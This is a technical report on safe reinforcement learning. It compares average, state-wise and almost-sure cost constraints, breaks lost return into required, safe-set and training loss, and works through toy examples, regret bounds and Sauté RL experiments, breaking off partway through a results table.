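# Performance cost of state-wise and almost-sure safety constraints in reinforcement learning

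## Constraints on average, in every state, and with certainty

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the program may do. A limit can hold on average over many runs, or at every moment of every run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the stricter kind usually brings more safety and lower performance. The size of the performance loss, and how much of it a better algorithm could recover, depend on definitions that researchers use inconsistently.

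### Return and cost

Picture a robot that delivers parcels along a busy pavement and must not hit anyone. In the vocabulary that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the robot is the agent, and the pavement with its pedestrians is the environment. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (its own position and speed, and where the people are) and takes an action $a_t$, such as steering or braking. It then receives a number $r_t$, the reward: perhaps a point for each parcel delivered, less a little for each second that passes. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (here, one delivery round):

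$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over all episodes the policy might produce, including the randomness in where each one starts. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below one, makes early rewards count more than late ones.

If collisions only deduct points from the robot's reward, it can still score higher by hitting someone when that saves enough time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should never get too close to a pedestrian to shorten a journey. Researchers therefore keep a signal separate from the reward, the cost $c_t$, which is never negative and rises above zero when something unsafe happens. States, actions and rewards together form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only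 on the present state and action. Adding costs and a limit on them makes it a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Solving a CMDP means finding the policy with the highest return among those that respect the limit.

### Four ways to set the limit

Most work in the field uses an expected-cost constraint, which caps the average total cost at a number $d$:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

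If each collision costs 1, costs are not discounted, and $d$ is 0.1, a robot that hits one person every ten rounds meets the limit. So does a robot that completes 99 rounds without a collision and hits ten people in the hundredth. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adopts this constraint, states that it does not guarantee a cost of at most $d$ on every trajectory. An average limit may still be good enough for costs such as wheel wear.

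A state-wise constraint applies at every step instead, with probability one:

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le w \quad \text{for every } t$$

For the delivery robot, $c$ might be its speed whenever a pedestrian is within two metres, and $w$ a slow walking pace. Driving slowly earlier in the round does not allow the robot to exceed $w$ later. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such methods by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), uses the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. The threshold $w$ is mostly a notational choice, because replacing $c$ with $\max(c - w, 0)$ turns "at most $w$ at every step" into "zero at every step". *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) similarly describes safety by a function $h(s)$ that is positive in a violation, and sets the cost to $\max(h(s), 0)$.

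A rule for every step also forces the agent to look ahead. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If a person stands 1.5 metres in front of it, it has touched nobody yet, and braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the states that satisfy the constraint now from the smaller set in which a given policy goes on satisfying it. A state is feasible if at least one policy avoids every future violation from there. In a world without randomness, Li and colleagues express this through the worst violation still to come under the most careful policy:

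$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

The feasible set contains every state where this value is zero or less. (Episodes that start outside it raise a separate difficulty, since no policy can then satisfy the constraint.)

Some harms accumulate, and for those the natural demand is a budget $\Delta$ on the total that no episode may exceed:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_t c_t \le \Delta\Big) = 1$$

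Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study this version in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, where "almost sure" means "with probability one". McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within budget at every moment. For non-negative, undiscounted costs the two requirements are equivalent, because the running total never falls. They differ when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. Fuel is McMahan and Zhu's main example, and they point out that having enough fuel on average does not keep a car running. But Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, list a robot's battery among the resources for which an average limit is suitable. McMahan and Zhu have the stronger argument, at least for a robot that would be stranded if its battery ran out halfway.

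Castellano and colleagues show the difference in a problem with a single repeated decision. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If damage must only average at most 5 units, the best policy that depends only on the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the second does more than 5 units of damage with probability $(5/6)^6$, or in about one episode in three. The guarantee does not reduce the return in this case, but it does require memory. Without a record of past damage, a policy can guarantee the limit only by always going right, which earns nothing.

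McMahan and Zhu prove that lowering the limit on average cost until the policy stops violating the budget can produce a policy that performs arbitrarily worse than the best one that respects the budget. Wachi and colleagues show that a budget translates exactly into a state-wise rule that the cost at each step may not exceed what remains of the budget.

The last version concerns where episodes begin. Let half the robot's rounds start at a quiet depot, with no collisions, and half at a school gate, with 0.2 collisions per round. The average is 0.1, which satisfies $d = 0.1$, while the rounds from the gate run at twice the limit. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, close this gap by applying the limit separately to each feasible start state $s$:

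$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big] \le d$$

One paper proves that if every start state is feasible, any policy that meets the per-start constraint also meets the averaged one, so the best return under the per-start constraint cannot be higher than the best return under the averaged one. Another theorem in the same paper states, under convexity assumptions, that it cannot be lower. Together, the results could show at most that the two best returns are equal, and they give no reason to expect a stricter constraint to raise the achievable return.

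### One word for several constraints

Ma and colleagues call their per-start limit "statewise", although it still averages over everything that happens after the start. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a "state-wise constrained Markov decision process" as one that limits the expected cost at each step, and its algorithm limits the expected value of the highest cost in an episode. The survey by Zhao and an overlapping team, also from 2023, uses the same name for a problem in which every transition must comply.

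These meanings differ widely. If the highest cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 1 in the tenth, its expected value is 0.1. This satisfies a limit of $w = 0.1$ on the expected maximum, even though the highest cost in the tenth episode is ten times $w$. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier algorithm ignores the variance of violations, so rare, large ones can persist. They add a multiple of the variance to the average before applying the limit, which makes compliance highly probable but not certain. More recent work often uses the strict meaning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, requires the constraint to hold at every time step.

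### Zero on average is zero with certainty

All of these distinctions matter when the limit is above zero, but they disappear when it is zero, which can be proved in a few lines.

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$, with $\gamma$ above zero. Since no single cost is negative, $C$ is never negative either. Now suppose that $C$ were at least some positive amount $\varepsilon$ with some positive probability $p$. Its average would then be at least $\varepsilon p$, which is more than zero. An average of exactly zero therefore rules out any positive cost, except on outcomes of probability zero. Conversely, if $C$ is zero with probability one, its average is zero. And a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. So

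$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] = 0 \iff \mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c_t = 0 \text{ for every } t\big) = 1$$

Almost-sure safety is therefore the ordinary CMDP with $d$ set to zero. Wagner and colleagues use one direction of this result to justify running standard CMDP algorithms on problems where no violation is acceptable. Castellano and colleagues use both directions in a proof, and McMahan and Zhu describe avoiding dangerous states as the zero-budget case of both expected-cost and anytime constraints. The argument also covers start states, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if each start that occurs with positive probability contributes zero, so low costs from the depot can no longer offset high costs from the school gate. The same argument applies to the expected maximum cost.

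The equivalence holds only if costs are non-negative. If recharging the robot counted as a cost of −1, the average could be zero even with one collision for every recharge. The equivalence also applies to exact averages, which an experimenter can only estimate from a finite number of episodes. A thousand delivery rounds without a collision are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision in about three rounds per thousand.

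### Three sources of lost return

Suppose an engineer trains the delivery robot under a strict constraint and finds that its return is well below the best that an average limit would allow. Part of the shortfall may be the true price of the constraint. The rest may come from an algorithm that is more timid than the constraint requires, or from training that went badly. To keep these apart, take four returns:

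- $J^*_{\text{avg}}$, the best return under the expected-cost constraint
- $J^*_{\text{strict}}$, the best return under the stricter constraint
- $J^*_{\text{set}}$, the best return among the policies that the algorithm treats as safe
- $J_{\text{trained}}$, the return of the policy that training produces

The total gap is then a sum in which the middle terms cancel:

$$J^*_{\text{avg}} - J_{\text{trained}} = \underbrace{(J^*_{\text{avg}} - J^*_{\text{strict}})}_{\text{required loss}} + \underbrace{(J^*_{\text{strict}} - J^*_{\text{set}})}_{\text{safe-set loss}} + \underbrace{(J^*_{\text{set}} - J_{\text{trained}})}_{\text{training loss}}$$

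This split is a convenience for comparing cases in this report, and its three names are not standard terms in the literature. Safe-set loss and training loss together make up overconservatism, the return that an agent gives up unnecessarily.

In a made-up example, the best robot under a limit on average danger earns a return of 100 by sometimes cutting through a crowded square. The best robot that never endangers anyone goes around the square and earns 92. The algorithm keeps its robot two metres from every pedestrian when half a metre would be enough, which lowers the best possible return to 80, and the trained robot earns only 70. Of the total loss of 30, the stricter constraint accounts for 8, the unnecessary distance for 12, and imperfect training for 10.

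Required loss cannot be negative if the nominally stricter constraint is in fact stricter. This always holds for a limit of zero, since a policy with no cost satisfies any average limit, but it needs checking for limits above zero. Following a calculation by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, a limit of $w$ per step permits a discounted total of up to $w(1-\gamma^{H+1})/(1-\gamma)$ in an episode whose last step is number $H$. With $w = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total in a long episode can reach nearly 10, so this per-step limit is not stricter than an average limit of 1.

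Many methods that must keep the agent safe during training confine the policy to a region that prior knowledge certifies as safe, and this restriction typically reduces performance. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues find that methods that enforce safety during training are generally more conservative than methods that aim for safety only once training has finished.

Training can lose return even when the set of safe policies is exactly right. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example for Constrained Policy Optimization, which ignores reward and reduces the safety cost as fast as it can whenever its current policy breaks the limit. The best safe plan passes through a state where one of the two actions is dangerous. The algorithm could learn to avoid that action, but it never raises the probability of entering the state, because entering exposes it to the danger. If the initial policy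 enters with probability 0.3, the algorithm never earns more than 30 per cent of the best safe return. Li and colleagues identify another source of loss. When a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a policy whose action distribution has a single peak cannot cover both routes without also covering the actions between them that lead to a collision, and it tends to settle on whichever route it found early.

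Nobody knows the three optimal values outside small problems, so experiments usually compare one trained agent with another. Imperfect training lowers the return of the agent under the average limit, which shrinks the measured gap and can even reverse it. If a state-wise method earns a higher return than an average-cost method, either the average-cost agent trained badly or one of the two agents broke its constraint.

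That last possibility spoils many comparisons, because a policy that still violates the constraint inflates its return by collecting reward in ways the constraint forbids. The training loss given by the formula can then be too small or even negative. In one of Wagner and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, with the cost limit at zero. CUP, an existing algorithm, earned a return of 7.2, and their own method earned 2.4. But CUP's average cost was 110, and only 15 per cent of its episodes were free of violations, against 68 per cent for their method. When they counted every episode with a violation as zero, CUP's score dropped to 0.95 and theirs to 1.6. This "safe reward" is a useful correction, but it raises the score when unsafe episodes have negative returns. On the same task, it raised Constrained Policy Optimization's score from −1.5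 to −1.3.

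## Small problems where the lost return can be calculated

In a problem with only a few states, the best return under each constraint can be calculated by hand. Because this involves no training, the difference between two of these returns is only the loss that the constraints require.

### Certainty cannot raise the best return

Suppose a policy keeps the total cost of every episode at or below 5. Numbers that never exceed 5 cannot average more than 5, so the policy also meets an average limit of 5. With $C$ for the total cost of an episode and $\Delta$ for the budget,

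$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C \le \Delta) = 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le \Delta$$

Every policy that always stays within the budget also satisfies an average limit of the same size. The best policy under the average limit therefore earns at least as much as the best policy under the budget, so the required loss is never negative.

The argument works only if both constraints count cost in the same way, as they do in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, which gives both the same discount factor and threshold. Both must also allow the same kinds of policy. A policy that stays within a budget may have to remember how much of it has been used, while researchers usually solve the average problem with policies that depend only on the current state. The comparison is still fair because memory never improves the best return under an average limit, an established result that Castellano and colleagues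 cite.

### The price of a tighter average limit

$V(d)$ is the best return under an average limit of $d$. It never falls as $d$ rises, because a policy that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one. It is also concave, so its slope never rises as $d$ grows.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that $V$ is concave by mixing policies. Suppose the best policy at $d = 0$ earns 1 and the best at $d = 0.01$ earns 10. If a fair coin toss before each episode decides which one to follow, the average cost is at most 0.005 and the average return is 5.5, so $V(0.005)$ is at least 5.5. The same works for a biased coin, so the graph of $V$ is never below a straight line between two of its points. The paper also shows that a single policy can match these averages without the coin. It describes a policy by its occupation measure, the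 discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in these shares, and any mixture of two policies' shares is the occupation measure of some single policy.

The slope of $V$ has a practical meaning. Many algorithms maximise return minus $\lambda$ times cost, where the weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. An inequality in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) shows that the best multiplier $\lambda^*$ at a limit $d$ is the slope of a line that touches $V$ at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else:

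$$V(d') \le V(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d)$$

So $\lambda^*$ is the return that one more unit of permitted cost would buy, at most. Setting $d' = 0$ gives

$$V(d) - V(0) \ge \lambda^* d$$

The average cost is zero exactly when the probability of a violation is zero, so the left-hand side is the return that must be lost to ban violations. An engineer who has solved the problem at an average limit $d$ can get a lower bound on this loss by multiplying two known numbers, without solving the stricter problem.

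Multipliers become less reliable at $d = 0$. Paternain and colleagues' main theorem shows that the right multiplier recovers the best constrained return, assuming that some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. No policy satisfies this assumption at $d = 0$, because costs can't be negative. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) bounds $\lambda^*$ by the range of the rewards divided by the gap between the limit and such a policy's cost, so the bound grows to infinity as the gap shrinks to zero. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the slope at zero is still finite, but it can be very steep.

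### A rare hazard

Let an agent make one decision per episode. A safe action pays 1. A risky action pays 10 and, with probability 0.01, causes a violation that costs 1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $q$, it earns $1 + 9q$ on average, at an average cost of $0.01q$. A limit of $d$ permits $q = 100d$, so

$$V(d) = 1 + 900d \qquad \text{for } 0 \le d \le 0.01$$

Above 0.01 the limit has no effect and $V$ stays at 10. If violations must never happen, $q$ has to be zero and the return is 1. Replacing an average limit of 0.01 with this requirement therefore lowers the return by 9, or nine tenths. The multiplier is 900, and $900 \times 0.01 = 9$, so the minimum loss from the previous formula is the exact loss here.

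If the hazard is one in a million, ten thousand times rarer than before, the same calculation gives $V(d) = 1 + 9{,}000{,}000d$ for limits $d$ up to one in a million. Requiring certain safety ($d = 0$) instead of allowing a one-in-a-million risk again reduces the return by 9. The loss is unchanged because an almost-sure constraint rules out every positive probability, however small. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) treats an action as unsafe if some chance of an unsafe event remains whatever the agent does afterwards.

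Avoiding one violation sacrifices 900 units of return with the common hazard and 9 million with the rare one. Giving up 9 million deliveries to stop a delivery robot from scraping a kerb would be absurd, but many people would accept that loss to stop it from killing someone. An almost-sure constraint commits the designer to accepting any loss of return to avoid a violation. This is the main reason to prefer a small average limit where violations are tolerable.

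The rare hazard also makes training harder. A method based on multipliers scores the risky action at 10 minus $\lambda$ times the probability of a violation. With the rare hazard, that score stays above 1 until $\lambda$ passes 9 million. Only about one in a million risky episodes would produce a violation, so an algorithm that raises $\lambda$ only after violations would keep choosing the risky action for a very long time.

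### Going left five times

Requiring a damage limit to hold with certainty, rather than on average, can also leave the maximum average return unchanged. In the left/right problem of Castellano and colleagues, each step to the left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, so no policy with an average damage of at most 5 can earn more than 5 on average. Going left exactly five times earns this maximum and always keeps damage within the budget of 5.

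A policy without memory that goes left with probability $p$ does so $p/(1-p)$ times on average, which is 5 when $p = 5/6$. Its average return is then the same as that of the policy that counts, but the standard deviation of its return is about 5.5 instead of zero. One in six episodes ends at once with no reward, and a third exceed 5 units of damage.

A policy without memory earns nothing if it must respect the budget. This loss of 5 is safe-set loss, which the constraint itself does not require. It occurs because the policy's choice can't depend on whether it is at the first step or the sixth, so going left has to be treated as unsafe every time.

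McMahan and Zhu prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps. A problem of that size is easy to construct. Let the first step cost 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step the agent may pay a cost of 1 to earn a prize $M$, and the budget is 1. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the prize whenever the first step was free, and earns $M/2$ on average. An agent without that memory must always refuse the prize. (Experiments with Sauté RL, an algorithm that gives the policy its remaining budget as an input, test the same omission in larger tasks.)

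Castellano and colleagues also try a version in which going left does damage only with probability 0.6. With a budget of 5, the agent goes left until the fifth unit of damage and then goes right. This takes $5/0.6 \approx 8.3$ steps on average, so its average return is about 8.3. Under an average limit of 5, the best policy without memory goes left with probability $5/5.6 \approx 0.89$ and has the same average return. The required loss is again zero, and the policy without memory again exceeds 5 units of damage in a third of its episodes.

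The paper's figure compares the two policies' returns episode by episode, and its caption describes those of the budget policy as "tightly concentrated around 10". Their exact average is 8.3, the most likely value is 7, and only about 27 per cent of episodes reach 10 or more. Their standard deviation is 2.4, which is small only in comparison with the 8.8 for the policy under the average limit. The paper also calls the return under the average limit $c$ essentially insensitive to $c$, but the mean return is $c/0.6$, so it doubles when $c$ does. Neither error affects the main finding that the budget makes damage predictable without lowering the average return.

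### Budgets that the agent cannot spend exactly

Requiring the agent to stay within the budget with certainty does not reduce the return in the left/right problem, because the agent can always continue until it has used the whole budget. It does reduce the return in the rare-hazard problem, where the agent acts only once and causes either one violation or none. Repeating the rare-hazard problem for 100 rounds per episode gives a case in between. In each round, the safe action still gives a reward of 1, and the risky action still gives a reward of 10 with a violation probability of 0.01.

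Always choosing the risky action earns 1,000 and causes an average of one violation per episode, so it satisfies an average limit of 1. Under a strict budget of 1 per episode, the agent can take the risky action until the first violation and must then choose the safe action. On average, it takes the risky action in 63.4 rounds and earns 671. The table gives the best returns for several limits, using each number as both the average limit and the per-episode budget.

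| Limit on violations | Best return, limit on the average | Best return, limit on every episode | Required loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 991 | 100 | 891 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 671 | 329 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 908 | 92 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |

The lost return depends heavily on which two limits are compared. If both limits are zero, the average and guaranteed constraints are the same and no return is lost. Replacing an average limit of 1 with a complete ban lowers the return by 900, while replacing it with a guarantee of at most three violations lowers it by only 20. When a few violations are survivable, a small guaranteed limit above zero can keep most of the return and still rule out the worst episodes.

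The third column also jumps from 100 to 671 between limits of 0.99 and 1, while the average-limit column rises smoothly. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best return under a budget on every episode can be discontinuous in both the budget and the costs. The slope of $V$ is therefore a poor guide to the value of slightly more budget, and linear programming, the standard method for average-limit problems, does not work here.

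This makes exact answers hard to obtain beyond small problems. McMahan and Zhu show that the budget problem includes the knapsack problem, in which a traveller picks the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Each step offers one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. Finding the best policy is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable when costs take a limited number of values, or when the designer allows the policy to exceed the budget slightly.

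The strict problem is simpler in one respect. McMahan and Zhu show that it always has a deterministic optimal policy, provided the policy tracks the cost so far. Under an average limit, the optimal policy often has to randomise, as in the rare-hazard problem whenever $d$ is strictly between 0 and 0.01.

### The smallest budget that makes an action safe

When damage at each step is either 0 or 1, an agent can work out which actions it can afford. Castellano and colleagues define $k^*(s,a)$ as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within it. They show that this number satisfies

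$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Big[ \mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \Big]$$

The maximum is over every next state $s'$ that has a positive probability. The term $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if damage is possible during the transition to $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore assumes that the environment produces the worst possible outcome and that the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards.

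In the left/right problem, going right ends the episode without damage, so it needs a budget of 0. Going left does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state, where it can go right, so it needs a budget of $1 + 0 = 1$. The agent may go left whenever at least one unit remains. These budgets are the same when the damage probability is 0.6, and would be even if it were one in a million, because $\mathbf{1}_d$ depends only on whether damage is possible.

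To compute $k^*$ in general, the algorithm of Castellano and colleagues sets every value to zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Starting from zero leads to the smallest solution, which matters because adding the same constant to every value of a solution gives another solution. A policy respects the budget exactly when it never takes an action whose $k^*$ exceeds the remaining budget. If the agent knows which transitions are possible, this rule excludes no safe action, so the safe-set loss is zero.

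An agent that lacks this knowledge can sample each pair of state and action and record which outcomes occur. It does not need accurate probabilities, only a complete list. Castellano and colleagues prove that the list is complete with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

samples of each pair, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\mu$ is the probability of the rarest possible transition. For two states, two actions and 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm is about 5.8. The left/right problem with damage probability 0.6 then needs 15 samples per pair, since its rarest outcome has probability 0.4. A hazard of one in a hundred needs 577, and a hazard of one in a million needs nearly 5.8 million.

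The paper describes this as very few samples, comparing the factor $1/\mu$ with the factor $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ for learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. The first factor is smaller only if the rarest transition is not too rare. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second factor is 100,000, so a hazard of one in a million takes longer to find than a good policy, ignoring constants and logarithms. Missing that hazard would make $k^*$ too low, and the agent would treat a dangerous action as safe and take it. The error would not reduce the return.

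Sampling every pair also requires a simulator, or a world in which the agent can try dangerous actions without unacceptable consequences. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that learns from the harm it suffers. The agent chooses among slot machines, some of which occasionally harm it, and drops a machine the first time it does harm. This rule never discards a safe machine, but it takes $1/\mu_a$ pulls on average to detect a machine that does harm with probability $\mu_a$. If the designer tolerates a small rate of harm, one harmful pull is not enough to reject a machine, so the agent needs a statistical test. The test will sometimes reject acceptable machines, which is a source of safe-set loss.

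### The price of learning what is safe

An agent that has to discover both the rewards and the dangers loses return while it learns. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, bound this loss for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. A state is unsafe if its cost $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and the agent sees only noisy measurements of the cost. Over $K$ episodes, the paper tracks two totals:

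$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\big), \qquad C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(c(s_h^k) - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the best return among policies that never reach an unsafe state, and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the return of the policy in episode $k$. The regret $R$ therefore measures the agent's loss relative to the best safe policy and excludes the return that even that policy must give up for safety. In the violation $C$, very safe steps do not offset dangerous ones.

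The SUCBVI algorithm treats a state as safe until measurements show otherwise. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states currently classified as unsafe and marks every state from which no action is sure to avoid them. It then plans for the highest return using only the actions that still look safe. With high probability, these always include every action that is actually safe, so the algorithm loses no return through excessive caution. However, it commits violations while learning which states are unsafe, and some violations are unavoidable for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the dangers.

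With $T = HK$ for the total number of steps, the theorem gives

$$R(K) = \widetilde{O}\big(\sqrt{H^2SAT}\big), \qquad C(K) = \widetilde{O}\big(\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2\big)$$

where $\widetilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. (The abstract has $H^3$ in place of $H^2$ in the regret, but the proof supports $H^2$.) Because the regret bound grows with the square root of $T$, four times as many episodes halve the bound on the average loss per episode. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the bound on total violation hardly grows with $T$ at all. The regret bound is the same as for UCBVI, the unconstrained algorithm on which SUCBVI builds, so in this setting the step-wise constraint does not slow the guaranteed rate of learning.

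No algorithm can do much better on violations. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most $HK/24$ in every problem, then its expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in some problem. Since an episode's return is at most $H$, the condition covers any algorithm that always stays within about 4 per cent of the maximum. The proof uses a tree of choices in which one leaf is safe but gives no reward, and all the others give high rewards. In one version, every rewarding leaf is slightly unsafe, and in another, one of them is safe. Because measurements are noisy, the agent must visit that leaf many times to tell the two versions apart. These visits accumulate violations if the leaf is unsafe, but an agent that avoids it loses the reward if it is safe.

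A further theorem shows that a constraint can turn an easy learning problem into a hard one. The construction adds an unsafe shortcut with a noticeably higher return than any safe route, while the safe routes have nearly equal returns. Without the constraint, the agent soon recognises the shortcut as best, and its regret grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. With the constraint, it must tell the safe routes apart, and any algorithm with a low enough total violation has regret of at least order $\sqrt{HST}$ in one of the constructed problems. The additional regret is return lost during training, although the constraint causes it.

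The paper also runs SUCBVI for 20,000 episodes in a grid with 25 states. SUCBVI's reward approaches the best that any safe policy can earn. UCBVI's reward approaches the best possible without the constraint, and the algorithms for limits on average violation approach a policy with low but positive expected violation. The paper plots rewards and violations but not regret, which can be negative for an algorithm that breaks the constraint.

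## Sauté RL: a cost budget that no episode may exceed

Exact solutions to the budget problem exist only when states and costs take few values, which is not the case for most robots. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), whose name is short for "safety augmented", turns the budget problem into one without a constraint, so that any standard learning algorithm can be applied to it. The paper's experiments measure how much return trained agents lose when every episode has to stay within a budget.

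### Putting the budget into the state

The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone. The designer sets a budget $d$, and the environment keeps a record $z_t$ of what remains of it:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, which equals 1 in all the Sauté experiments, so $z_t$ is the budget minus the cost so far. The agent receives $z_t$ along with its usual observations. For example, if a delivery robot may spend ten seconds close to pedestrians and has spent six, $z_t$ is four seconds. Because costs are never negative, keeping $z_t$ at or above zero at every step is the same as keeping the total cost within the budget.

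The environment also changes the reward. While the budget lasts, the agent receives its normal reward $r_t$. Once the budget is overspent, it receives a penalty of $n$ at every step instead:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

### Why a finite penalty is only an approximation

The equivalence theorem applies when the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite. If the modified problem then has an optimal policy with a finite expected return, that policy is also the best among those that respect the budget with probability one. Any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected return minus infinity, so a policy with a finite expected return almost surely stays within it. For such policies, the rewards are the same in both problems. If no policy can almost surely stay within the budget, every policy has an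 expected return of minus infinity and the theorem does not apply.

Training needs a finite $n$. A second theorem shows that the best policy for a finite $n$ depends only on the current state and the remaining budget, and that the optimal value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a compact set of actions and transition probabilities that vary continuously. It does not establish how large $n$ has to be.

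The rare-hazard problem shows how large the penalty $n$ may need to be. Suppose the budget is zero and the penalty replaces the reward whenever a violation occurs. The risky action is then worth $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01n$, which is more than the safe action's 1 until $n$ reaches 890. For a hazard of one in a million, $n$ must reach about 9 million. With any smaller penalty, the optimal policy for the modified problem takes the risk. With a finite $n$, an agent will therefore accept violations if it gains enough from them.

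### Two pendulums

Sootla and colleagues trained each agent with five random seeds and usually tested each result on 100 episodes. They compared Sauté with methods that limit the average cost, namely Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and Lagrangian methods.

In the first task, the agent swings a hanging pole upright, with a cost budget of 30 per episode. Each step incurs a cost when the pole is between −25 and 75 degrees from vertical, a range that includes the upright position. The researchers applied Sauté to three general-purpose algorithms, PPO, TRPO and SAC. Every test episode stayed within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some episodes. The paper describes the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but 500 episodes without a violation cannot rule out a rate of up to about six violations per thousand episodes.

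Sauté trailed the Lagrangian versions least when both used TRPO, which is partly why the team chose TRPO for the remaining experiments. On the same task, they also tried two model-based algorithms, MBPO and PETS, which learn to predict the environment. Both stayed within the budget but lost some return.

The second task is to balance two linked poles for up to 200 steps, with a cost budget of 40. Holding the first pole exactly upright incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, so the budget allows 80 such steps. Reward and cost rise together, much as in the left/right problem, where a guaranteed budget required no loss of return. Sauté achieved the best overall performance. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO met the limit on average, but by pursuing reward from some starting positions and low cost from others. Their returns and costs varied widely, and some episodes looked like those of an unconstrained agent.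 An average limit also permits policies that split the cost evenly across starting positions, but it does not favor them during training.

### Reacher and Safety Gym

The other tasks were Reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, and two tasks built on the Safety Gym benchmark. In these two, a simulated robot (a simple "point" or a car) drives to a goal beside an unsafe region and incurs a cost for every step inside that region. The budget was 10 for Reacher and 20 for the Safety Gym tasks.

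The comparison also included two other Lagrangian methods, PID-Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller, and a CVaR variant, which limits the conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes. The figures below come from training episodes, and each cost entry gives the mean followed by the 99th percentile.

| Method | Reacher return | Reacher cost | Point return | Point cost | Car return | Car cost |
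|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −60.85 | 18.2 / 19.4 | 2.89 | 16.2 / 55.1 | 2.96 | 19.9 / 68.0 |
| Sauté | −61.35 | 4.5 / 9.1 | 2.77 | 0.2 / 0 | 2.81 | 0.2 / 0 |
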